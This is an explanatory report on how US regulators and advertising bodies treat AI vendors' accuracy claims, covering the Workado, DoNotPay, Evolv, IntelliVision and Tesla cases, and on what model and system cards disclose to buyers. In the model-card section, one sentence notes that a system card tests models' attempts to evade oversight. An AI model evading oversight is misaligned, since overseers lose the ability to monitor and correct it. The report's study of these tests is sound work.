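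The FTC (1983) considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy. The agency doesn't have to show that the advertisement fooled anyone, and it presumes that express claims are material. A vendor that puts "98% accurate" in a headline would therefore have trouble arguing that buyers didn't care about the figure.

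### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for its claims comes from a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the Duke Law Journal, describes television advertisements in which Pfizer said its product Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". Before the campaign, Pfizer had injected an ingredient into guinea pigs but had not tested whether the product relieved pain in people.

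The FTC decided that Pfizer didn't necessarily need well-controlled scientific studies. But it also ruled that making a claim without a reasonable basis is unfair even if the claim is true, because the buyer bears the risk that the product won't work. It is also unfair to competitors, who may lose customers to a seller that has no evidence. Hobbs, who helped draft the decision as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false-advertising cases.

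If a vendor advertises in March that its contract-reading tool is 95% accurate but doesn't test it until June, the vendor broke the law in March, even if the test shows 97% accuracy. In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC said it may consider evidence gathered after the ad ran when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, or how broad an order should be. If the late evidence proves the claim true, the FTC will often drop the matter, but it doesn't have to.

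The amount of evidence a vendor needs depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors. The 1972 version included how specific the claim was and how much buyers were likely to rely on it. The 1984 statement lists six factors, which would lead to very different tests for an app that names birds and a tool that clears skin lesions without a doctor:

| Factor | Bird app | Skin-cancer tool |
|---|---|---|
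| Type of claim | "Names most garden birds" | "Misses fewer than 1% of cancers" |
| Product | A cheap phone app | A medical device |
| Consequences of a false claim | A wrong name in a notebook | An untreated cancer |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Hobbyists find an app that works | Clinics can see urgent patients sooner |
| Cost of the evidence | Low, because labelled bird photographs are plentiful | High, because finding 299 cancers takes about 5,000 urgent referrals |
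| What experts consider reasonable | Perhaps a few hundred new photographs | A clinical study on the intended patients |

The factors can conflict. Testing the skin-cancer tool is expensive, which favors accepting less evidence, but a false claim could kill someone, which favors demanding more. The FTC hasn't said how to weight the factors. According to a complaint in the Duke article, an advertiser could work through them carefully only for the FTC to reach the opposite result. But a single fixed standard would be far too strict for the bird app or far too lax for the skin-cancer tool.

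### Claims about proof, and puffery

A vendor has more to prove if it advertises its evidence as well as its product. "Our tool finds 95% of fractures" is an *efficacy claim*, and the Pfizer factors determine how much evidence it needs. "Tests prove that our tool finds 95% of fractures" is an *establishment claim*, because it suggests scientific proof. *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015), an appeals court decision about pomegranate juice, explains the difference. If an advertisement cites specific evidence, such as a trial at three hospitals, the vendor must have that evidence. If it only says "clinically proven", the vendor needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

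The FTC also expects sellers to have whatever type of evidence their advertisements imply they have. A precise figure like 98.3% may imply a test even if the advertisement doesn't mention one, because few buyers would think it was a guess.

POM had sponsored a study in which ten patients with narrowed arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year, and a measure of plaque fell by up to 30%. A later study of 289 people found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure. The court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertising was deceptive. An AI vendor would take a similar risk if it advertised 98% accuracy from a test on 100 cases after a later test on 2,000 cases had shown 85%. Calling the 98% result "promising" or "preliminary" probably wouldn't help, because POM had used both words and the FTC concluded that they didn't change the overall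 impression.

The decision also limits how much evidence the FTC can demand. The agency had ordered POM to have at least two randomized controlled trials supporting any claim that its products treat or prevent a disease. The court accepted a requirement of one trial but found that the FTC had not justified requiring two in every case. If the FTC demanded 10,000 test cases for every AI accuracy claim, a court might object for the same reason.

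Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The smartest assistant on the planet" is probably puffery, but "reads X-rays better than a radiologist" is a factual claim, because it can be tested. Puffery can be hard to tell from a factual claim. The Duke article describes a case in which the FTC let a company call an inflatable swimming aid "invisible", because the agency thought that claim too far-fetched to pursue, but didn't let it say "unsinkable". "Hallucination-free" is more like "unsinkable", because a lawyer could believe it and be harmed.

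Extravagant language can also make a seller's other claims more persuasive. The FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase added to the impression that the antenna was better than others. Still, the puffery exception gives vendors a reason to be vague. A company that replaces "98% accurate" with "amazing accuracy" probably needs less evidence and gives its customers less information.

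A footnote won't necessarily keep a specific claim from being deceptive. The FTC warned in 1983 that reasonable customers may glance only at the headline, so "98% accurate" in large type could still mislead them even with "on academic abstracts" in small type underneath.

### How Workado got its 98%

Workado's advertisements didn't even have the footnote. The company, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its detector mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It said the detector could predict with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was human-written or AI-generated, and that its training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and had not trained it itself.

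The students had trained their model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on other academic and non-academic texts. Workado took its 98.3% from their published results on academic texts. Workado didn't test the detector on marketing copy, or on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which its advertisements also named. On a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic texts, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

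The complaint shows that the 53% figure is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it flagged. But when the FTC announced the case, it called the figure the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector correctly left alone about 96% of the human ones, while a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether a detector would flag an AI-written draft, which is the complaint's example, but unfair for an editor checking a mixture of texts.

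Both figures are far below 98%, and the FTC didn't have to establish the detector's exact accuracy. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It didn't have to pay anything, but it had to email its customers about the settlement, and each future violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

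### The evidence and records in the order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that the claims are true. This means tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise, which qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. If experts in the field would expect scientific evidence, the evidence must consist of tests, analyses, research or studies.

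The evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" when judged alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence. A test on research abstracts would be poor evidence for a claim about marketing copy, and a test on 20 marketing texts would be too small. Timeliness matters because Workado must have adequate evidence each time it makes the claim. If people start using a new AI model whose writing is harder to detect, an old test may no longer support the advertisement.

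The order also lists the records that Workado must keep:

| Records | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|
| Test protocols, changes to them, and reasons for the methods and metrics | Whether Workado changed the test to get a better score |
| The test data | Whether a repeat of the test gives the same result |
| Where the data came from and how much of it belongs to each class | Whether the mix of human and AI-written text flatters the detector |
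| How Workado processed the test data, and how this differed from the training data | Whether processing made the test easier |
| Steps to avoid overlap between training and test data | Whether the model had already seen the answers |
| Reasons why the data suit the expected uses | Whether the test texts resemble what customers submit |
| Statistical analyses, including early ones and confusion matrices | Which kinds of error the detector makes |
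| Tests, complaints and other evidence against the claim | Whether Workado left out bad results |

The record of class balance, meaning the shares of AI-written and human-written texts in the test set, would matter a great deal for this product. With a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 96%, the detector would be about 75% accurate on an even split and about 92% accurate if only a tenth of the texts were AI-written. Workado could therefore raise its advertised accuracy just by changing the mix, even though the detector would still miss almost half of the AI-written texts.

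The list covers most of what a careful tester would want to see, but Workado's duty is mainly to keep the documents. If Workado did nothing to prevent overlap between its training and test data, it would have no documents on prevention to keep. The omission would weaken its evidence in an investigation, but its customers might never find out.

The FTC can demand records on ten days' notice, but customers have no right to see them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this requirement, although its definitions still refer to one.

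### The requests for independent testing

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC for a stronger order against Workado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wanted Workado to have its claims independently verified before making them. EPIC argued that ordinary customers can't test AI products and that companies can't be trusted to check their own. It also asked the FTC to treat Workado's conduct specifically as an unfair practice. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to publish how well its detection tools work and tell customers that they could cancel.

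The FTC declined in letters to both groups. It agreed that substantiation is important and can include independent testing, but thought the order already adequately addressed the alleged conduct. Workado must have sufficient evidence for every claim and keep that evidence.

The facts of the case partly support the FTC. The students who made the model had no stake in Workado's sales, and they had already published results that contradicted its advertisements. An outside tester who used only academic abstracts might well have confirmed the 98%. What Workado lacked was a test on the kind of writing its customers submit, which the order does address. (Outsiders can also misread results. EPIC's letter describes the AUROC figures for Epic's sepsis model as percentages of accuracy.)

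But the FTC's reply doesn't answer EPIC's point about trust. Workado can still choose the testers and the data, and nobody outside the company has to check its work unless the FTC investigates. A company that picked the most flattering of several published results could be just as selective with its own results.

### What the order means for other vendors

The order lasts 20 years, but it binds only Workado and its successors, and only for products that detect AI-generated content. It would not cover a Workado translation tool, for example, although section 5 would apply as it does to other advertisers. Other vendors can use the order as a guide to what the FTC expects, but it's a settlement, so no court has ruled on whether its requirements are reasonable. Future enforcement also depends partly on changing federal policy.

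The order also sets no numerical threshold. If Workado tested a new version on 100 marketing texts and got 98 right, it would be unclear from the order whether the company could advertise "98% accurate" or only the lower confidence bound of 93.8%. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, recommends results that are statistically significant at the 95% confidence level and that typical customers can expect under normal conditions, though the order doesn't require this. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 98%, a vendor would need to test 149 cases without an error.

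It is even harder to know which methods are "generally accepted". In the POM case, medical researchers testified that experts in cardiology and urology require randomized trials for claims about treating disease. AI testers have no comparable agreement on how to grade free-form answers or how many times to repeat a task. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still being developed. One vendor could find an expert to defend a weak test, while another might pay for a good test without knowing whether the FTC would accept it. But the flexible wording also lets the standard rise as testing improves, without a new order.

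The FTC has dealt with a similar problem by choosing a test itself. Its R-value rule sets a method for measuring how well home insulation works and requires sellers to disclose the result in advertising. The FTC reasoned that buyers couldn't reasonably protect themselves without a standard measure. A rule like this might work for a narrow AI task, such as detecting AI-written text. It would need frequent updates, though, because new models write differently and developers could train their products on any public test set.

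### Business buyers and competitors

Section 5 can also protect business customers. In its Workado complaint, the FTC treated marketers and advertisers as consumers, though many would have used the detector for work. But the FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable member of its target audience would understand it, so it would consider doctors' knowledge when judging a drug advertisement aimed at them. A vendor selling to hospitals could probably assume that its readers understand "sensitivity", but the maker of a consumer app could not.

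A buyer's expertise is less useful when the seller hides important facts, such as which patients it left out of a test. The FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over inexpensive products that buyers can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. That reason rarely applies to AI systems sold to businesses.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a business that bought an overstated product has to rely on its contract or other laws. A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law covering false advertising that harms a company's business. Tushnet (2026), in *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against sellers*, describes a case that clearly parallels Workado's. Fella, a company selling weight-loss drugs, advertised an average weight loss of 22.5% for an oral drug, but the figure came from Eli Lilly's trial of an injectable one. The court rejected Fella's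 argument that Lilly had no right to sue because the two companies weren't competitors and Lilly couldn't match its lost sales closely to Fella's gains. A company with a well-tested AI detector might likewise be able to sue a rival whose advertised accuracy figure came from a test of something else.

A competitor generally has to prove more than the FTC, which can win by showing that the seller had no reasonable basis for the claim. The competitor has to show that the claim was false or misleading. A federal appeals court ruled against the company that sued in a dispute over which of two companies was the first African American-owned bourbon distiller, because it had identified neither an unambiguously false statement nor evidence of deception (Tushnet, 2026, *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement*). A bare "98% accurate" could be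 similarly hard to challenge because it is too vague to disprove.

Criticising the other company's test may not be enough either. Johnson & Johnson promoted a study that it said showed a roughly 50% lower risk of death with its prostate-cancer drug than with Bayer's. Bayer alleged severe flaws in the study's methods, but a court refused to halt the advertising while the case continued (Tushnet, 2026, *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes*). An AI company that objects to a rival's benchmark might therefore have to run its own test to show that the rival's claim is false.

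Competitors do have some advantages, since they often have the expertise to test a rival's product, and an advertisement that directly compares the products can make harm easier to show. *Novo struggles once again to allege deception by sellers of compounded drugs* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a case in which the court was inclined to presume harm because the advertisements directly compared the two companies' products. Software companies have also used the law. In October 2025, a court ruled that Skillz's claims against Papaya Gaming, a rival maker of mobile games played for money, must go to trial. According to Tushnet, the dispute is about Papaya's use of bots in games it described as "fair" and "skill-based".

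Winning compensation is harder. Tushnet cites an August 2025 appeals court ruling in a dispute between CareDx and Natera as evidence that damages remain difficult to prove. A vendor may also decide not to sue if its own accuracy claims are just as poorly supported, because its rival could bring the same complaint against it.

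## Accuracy claims that authorities and advertising bodies have challenged

Since 2024, US authorities and the advertising industry's own watchdog have challenged AI performance claims ranging from precise error rates to product names. Most cases ended in settlements or recommendations, so the public record shows the objections more clearly than it shows how accurate the products were.

### A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000

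Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. When announcing a settlement with the company, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said that Pieces had developed its own metrics, including a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", to support the claim that its products were "highly accurate". Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) mentions a second metric, the "critical hallucination rate".

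The Attorney General called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals, but the announcement includes no corrected rate or explanation of how investigators reached that conclusion. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its rate, and told HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

An outsider can't tell who is right. Supporting the claim would take about 300,000 error-free summaries, and a hospital would have trouble noticing if the claim was false. If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised limit, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would still have a 90% chance of finding none. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe, and the company selling the product designed the metric.

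Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. The agreement lasts five years, but the Attorney General can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could write "ironclad" demand letters and sue anyone at the press of a button, but it didn't advertise an error rate. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that called the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own work.

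The FTC took these statements to mean that the service operated like a human lawyer. A company could test that claim by giving lawyers and the software the same problems, then having other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of the documents that most of these features produced, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. When a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for only a short phrase about the incident, then wrote a half-page letter demanding money.

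The FTC therefore didn't have to work out how often the letters were wrong. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. At the subscription price of $36 every two months, about 900 customers would have paid that much in a year. Under the order, DoNotPay also needs adequate proof before it can claim again that the service works like a human lawyer.

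A formal order was probably necessary. DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that the company would stop calling its product the world's first robot lawyer, but it kept doing so.

### Scanners that find every weapon

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered security scanners, and more than 800 US schools had them when the FTC took action in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv had also said they were more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

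In October 2022, Evolv's equipment reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define this rate. It probably means that half of the people without weapons set off an alarm, which would be about 500 false alarms for every 1,000 students. It is less likely to mean that half of the alarms were false, because so few students carry weapons that even a good scanner would raise mostly false alarms.

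Evolv advertised, without qualification, that its scanners would catch weapons and ignore laptops. A scanner can catch every weapon by stopping everyone or ignore every laptop by stopping no one, but doing both is hard. When Evolv introduced a setting in 2023 to catch more knives, it warned customers that the scanners would still miss some and that false alarms would increase.

In December 2024, a court approved the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Like Workado, Evolv needs "competent and reliable evidence" for future performance claims. It didn't have to pay anything, but it had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools couldn't cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after using the first ones for more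 than 45 days. The order doesn't include a reason for these exclusions, but such schools had generally had more opportunity to judge the product. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, supported the complaint but not the right to cancel.

Evolv Technology (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts. That isn't strong evidence that the scanners work as advertised, since a school that has already installed a scanner may prefer an imperfect one to none. In a statement in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said the FTC had challenged its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products. The FTC's announcement leaves the overall detection rate unknown, but a scanner's efficacy is hard to separate from whether it detects weapons.

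### Face recognition with "zero" bias

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses, and its parent company built the software into home-security products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, IntelliVision claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on "millions of faces", and could not be fooled by a photo or video.

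The FTC had unusually good evidence against the first claim because IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which publishes its test results. In December 2023, none of the algorithms was among the 100 best by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two images of the same person. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The training claim was wrong too, because IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

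Software can rank low and still be accurate enough for its purpose. If the top 150 algorithms all make very few mistakes, the 120th may be adequate for a door lock. But IntelliVision had made a claim about its rank, so the ranking was enough to contradict it.

Testing can't prove the claim of zero bias, because it can only show that any difference between groups is probably smaller than some amount. It's also unclear what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that equal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. But a company that doesn't choose a definition must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates.

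Ferguson, who is now the FTC's chairman, was writing only about bias, but his argument would also apply to a product advertised only as "98% accurate". If reasonable buyers could take this to mean either that 98% of all answers are right or that the product catches 98% of the cases it looks for, the vendor would need evidence for both, unless it specified which one it meant.

The FTC's final order requires IntelliVision to support future claims about accuracy, bias and resistance to spoofing with competent and reliable testing. The FTC did not mention a payment in its announcement.

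### Tesla's "Autopilot"

A product's name can imply a claim about how well it works. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, decided that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had also advertised that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars needed a driver's supervision when Tesla made these claims, and they still did at the time of the decision.

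The case didn't depend on how often the software made mistakes. A car that drives 10,000 miles between serious errors still needs a supervising driver if its maker relies on that driver to catch them.

An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could either stop using the name for its driver-assistance software or confirm that its cars could operate without active human monitoring.

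In February 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* reported that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licences. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla is also contesting the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* describes a complaint dated 13 February 2026, in which the company argues that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla had earlier objected that no customer had reported a problem. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the names were clear, because a driver who overestimates the software may not realise it until something goes wrong.

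### Two baby monitors

The US advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD) of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. NAD's recommendations aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers can cite them (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*).

In December 2025, BBB National Programs (2025) reported on the Tiny Traveler, a baby monitor that Horizon Brands advertised as "AI-powered" and able to detect laughing and crying. In the company's internal tests, the monitor was about 89% accurate at detecting laughter and 78% at detecting crying. Its "virtual fence" alerts were about 90% accurate. The monitor could read the baby's face only from a certain distance and with the baby in the frame.

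NAD accepted the "AI-powered" claim because the monitor contains an AI chip, which shows how little that claim implies about performance. But it found the tests of laugh and cry detection too limited. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* adds that the sample was small and that NAD seemed concerned that it hadn't seen the method for the motion tests. A small sample leaves the true detection rate uncertain. If Horizon had tested the monitor on 50 cries and it had detected 39, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 64% to 88%.

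NAD recommended that Horizon clearly disclose the monitor's limits and stop suggesting that it could "ensure" a baby's safety so that parents could "rest easy", and Horizon agreed. Katten, a law firm, calls this the only NAD decision of 2025 to examine both whether a product was AI-powered and whether its advertising overstated the AI's reliability.

A few months later, NAD approved a similar-sounding claim. BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel’s AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026) concerns Dorel bassinets that use AI to tell parents whether a crying baby "might be sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated, or hungry". Dorel showed about 92% accuracy, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*.

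Dorel's score was only slightly higher than Horizon's 89% for laughter, but its evidence was much better. It had peer-reviewed research on the underlying model and could show that the technology was just as accurate once installed in the bassinets. Its wording was also more modest, since "might be" doesn't promise a correct answer. NAD said that judging an AI claim means looking at the training data, tests on new data, and whether the model works in the product being sold. A vendor that only quotes a model developer's benchmark score would fail the last check.

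### What changed in federal policy

The FTC brought the DoNotPay, Evolv and IntelliVision cases under the Biden administration. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review its existing orders and the investigations begun under Biden, and to seek changes to any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The clearest result so far is the FTC's reversal of its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. Under its previous leadership, the FTC had alleged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people, and the company had agreed to stop offering the review service. DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency set the order aside in December 2025. The FTC concluded that the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool illegal, and that the complaint had not alleged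 that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that users would break the law with it.

This reversal doesn't help a vendor that exaggerates its product's accuracy, because the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the tool. The FTC finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out, and it has continued to act against false capability claims. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI abilities in 2025. Many recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, and in some the FTC also charged suppliers for giving resellers deceptive marketing material. A developer that gives its resellers an inflated accuracy figure could face the same charge.

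In several of these cases, the product didn't do what the seller described at all. Cox Media Group and two smaller companies marketed "Active Listening", an AI service that supposedly targeted ads using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The proposed orders, which DiResta described in August 2026, would require Cox to pay $880,000 and the other two companies $25,000 each.

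In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that people expect AI products to aim for truthful answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it steers answers towards some other goal without telling them. The company could avoid the problem with a clear and prominent disclosure, but not with a notice buried in the terms of service.

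The proposal is mainly about companies altering outputs, not about vendors proving how accurate their products are. It says that wrong answers don't necessarily break the law by themselves, but misrepresenting how likely they are can. This adds little for buyers, because the rules on deceptive advertising already covered such misrepresentations.

The main idea could be hard to apply because developers often train models to balance accuracy against other aims, such as keeping answers short or declining dangerous requests, and it isn't obvious when this becomes suppression. A company could also disclose its aims prominently without telling customers how often the product is wrong. The statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it.

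### Which claims lead to action

Regulators have mostly challenged sweeping claims, such as that a product detects "all" weapons or has "zero" bias, and claims about products used in sensitive places like hospitals and schools. Few of the cases depended on a measured error rate.

| Case | Evidence about accuracy | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | The company's own disputed rate | None |
| DoNotPay | No tests of most legal features | $193,000 |
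| Evolv | Reported failures and a false alarm rate after a settings change | None |
| IntelliVision | NIST's published tests | None mentioned |
| Workado | The student developers' published tests | None |
| Tesla | None needed, because the cars required supervision | None |
| Horizon Brands | The company's own limited tests | None |

Independent measurements were central only to the IntelliVision and Workado cases, and in both the results were already public. This is a good reason to publish test results even when no buyer asks for them, because a regulator with a small staff can easily compare them with an advertisement. Without NIST's rankings, the FTC could still have asked IntelliVision for its evidence, but it would have been much harder to allege that the accuracy claim was false.

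The largest judgments involved claims about earnings. The FTC's proposed order against Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its products, includes an $18 million judgment. FBA Machine, which allegedly guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software, agreed to a $15.7 million judgment. Its customers had allegedly lost more than $15 million. The FTC suspended part of the judgment because the defendants had limited ability to pay. The harm from a scanner that misses more knives than its buyers expected is much harder to measure in dollars.

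When a company has sold a real product with an inflated accuracy figure, the immediate consequences have usually been an order to have evidence for future claims, plus legal fees and bad publicity. Violating an FTC order can be expensive, but only companies the agency has already caught face that risk.

None of these cases involved a vendor that advertised 95% accuracy on invoices when a better test would have shown 88%. Such a claim could easily mislead a business buyer, but to challenge it a regulator would have to argue about sampling and grading, and the harm would be less dramatic than a stabbing at a school. So buyers shouldn't assume that a figure is sound just because no authority has objected to it.

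## What model cards and system cards tell a buyer

A buyer who wants to check an advertised figure can start with the developer's documentation. AI developers usually release a major model with a *model card* or *system card*, which describes the model or system, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. Some public buyers in the United States ask vendors for these cards, and US rules require similar disclosures for some clinical software.

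### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page record of its version, intended uses, test data and results. Makers of electronic parts already published datasheets showing how each part performed under different test conditions, but machine learning had nothing similar. The record would also list unsuitable uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains. A line such as "tested on research abstracts, not for marketing copy" would have contradicted Workado's advertising.

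The central proposal of "Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, was to report results separately by group and by condition. Developers had released face-recognition software and other products whose errors fell mostly on certain people, and outsiders discovered this only once the products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face-recognition systems couldn't detect her face, then helped to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. The paper also called for separate results for different equipment, such as cameras, and surroundings, such as poor lighting. For invoice software, the equivalents might be the supplier's country, the type of scanner and whether the invoice is handwritten.

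One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample model cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. At the threshold they chose, the program's four overall error rates were all between 4% and 14%. Splitting the results by sex showed that the program missed more smiles on men. Splitting them by age as well showed that it wrongly labelled many older men as smiling. Each split leaves fewer cases per group, so they also asked for confidence intervals.

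The second example card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. That difference is a good reason to write a new card for every release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper says a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading results, and it also recommends outside audits.

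### Looking for invoices and contracts

Cards have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has more than 200 pages. About 40 cover capabilities, and most of the rest cover safety, including weapons, cyberattacks and attempts to evade oversight. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for Anthropic's November model, discusses much the same safety topics.

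Someone buying invoice software won't find a test of invoice processing in the capabilities section of the Fable 5.1 card. The closest tests are these:

| Test | Work tested | Fable 5.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | 133 questions about tables in old US Treasury bulletins | 69.0% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 requests about professional documents | 85.4% of grading criteria met |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows in a simulated company | 31.4% of tasks |
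| Toolathlon | 108 tasks using office, sales and other software | 77.8% in one attempt, 73.1% in all three |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,235 legal tasks | 19.1% of tasks fully passed, 90.8% of criteria met |

A buyer of contract-review software gets more useful information. The Legal Agent Benchmark gives the model a set of documents and a short request, like one a partner might send a junior lawyer. Another AI model marks the result against criteria written by experts, typically 56 per task. At the average rate, the model would miss about five criteria on a task with 56. A vendor could truthfully advertise "over 90% of legal criteria met" for a model that fully passed fewer than one task in five.

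Anthropic published both figures, along with the number of runs (five), an uncertainty of 0.92 points on the stricter score, and the ways its set-up differed from the public one. It also gave results from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, on 120 tasks that aren't public, of which the model fully passed 16.7%. This is far better than a bare percentage. But the 1,235 tasks cover 24 areas of law, and the card gives only a combined score, so a buyer can't tell whether the model does better on leases than on mergers.

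The multilingual results have the same problem. Anthropic warns that Claude's output quality varies by language, but reports a single average of 94.0% for a knowledge test in 42 languages, including French, Yoruba and Igbo. That average could hide a very poor score in one language. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to split results like this.

Some of the card's warnings would help a buyer. One is that scores on OfficeQA depend heavily on the scaffold. Anthropic gave its models the Treasury documents as extracted text, and its previous model scored 67.1% on the harder questions. When Databricks, which created the test, had that model read the documents as images, it scored 57.9%. The second figure is more relevant to a buyer who receives scanned invoices, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. With only 133 questions, chance could move a score by up to about eight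 points, so Fable 5.1's two-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

Cards could more often report what Anthropic reports for Toolathlon, which is both a model's average success rate and the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all three attempts. Opus 5 averaged 80.6%, higher than Fable 5.1, but both models succeeded in all three attempts on 73.1% of tasks. A buyer who saw only the averages would have thought Opus 5 the better choice for unattended work.

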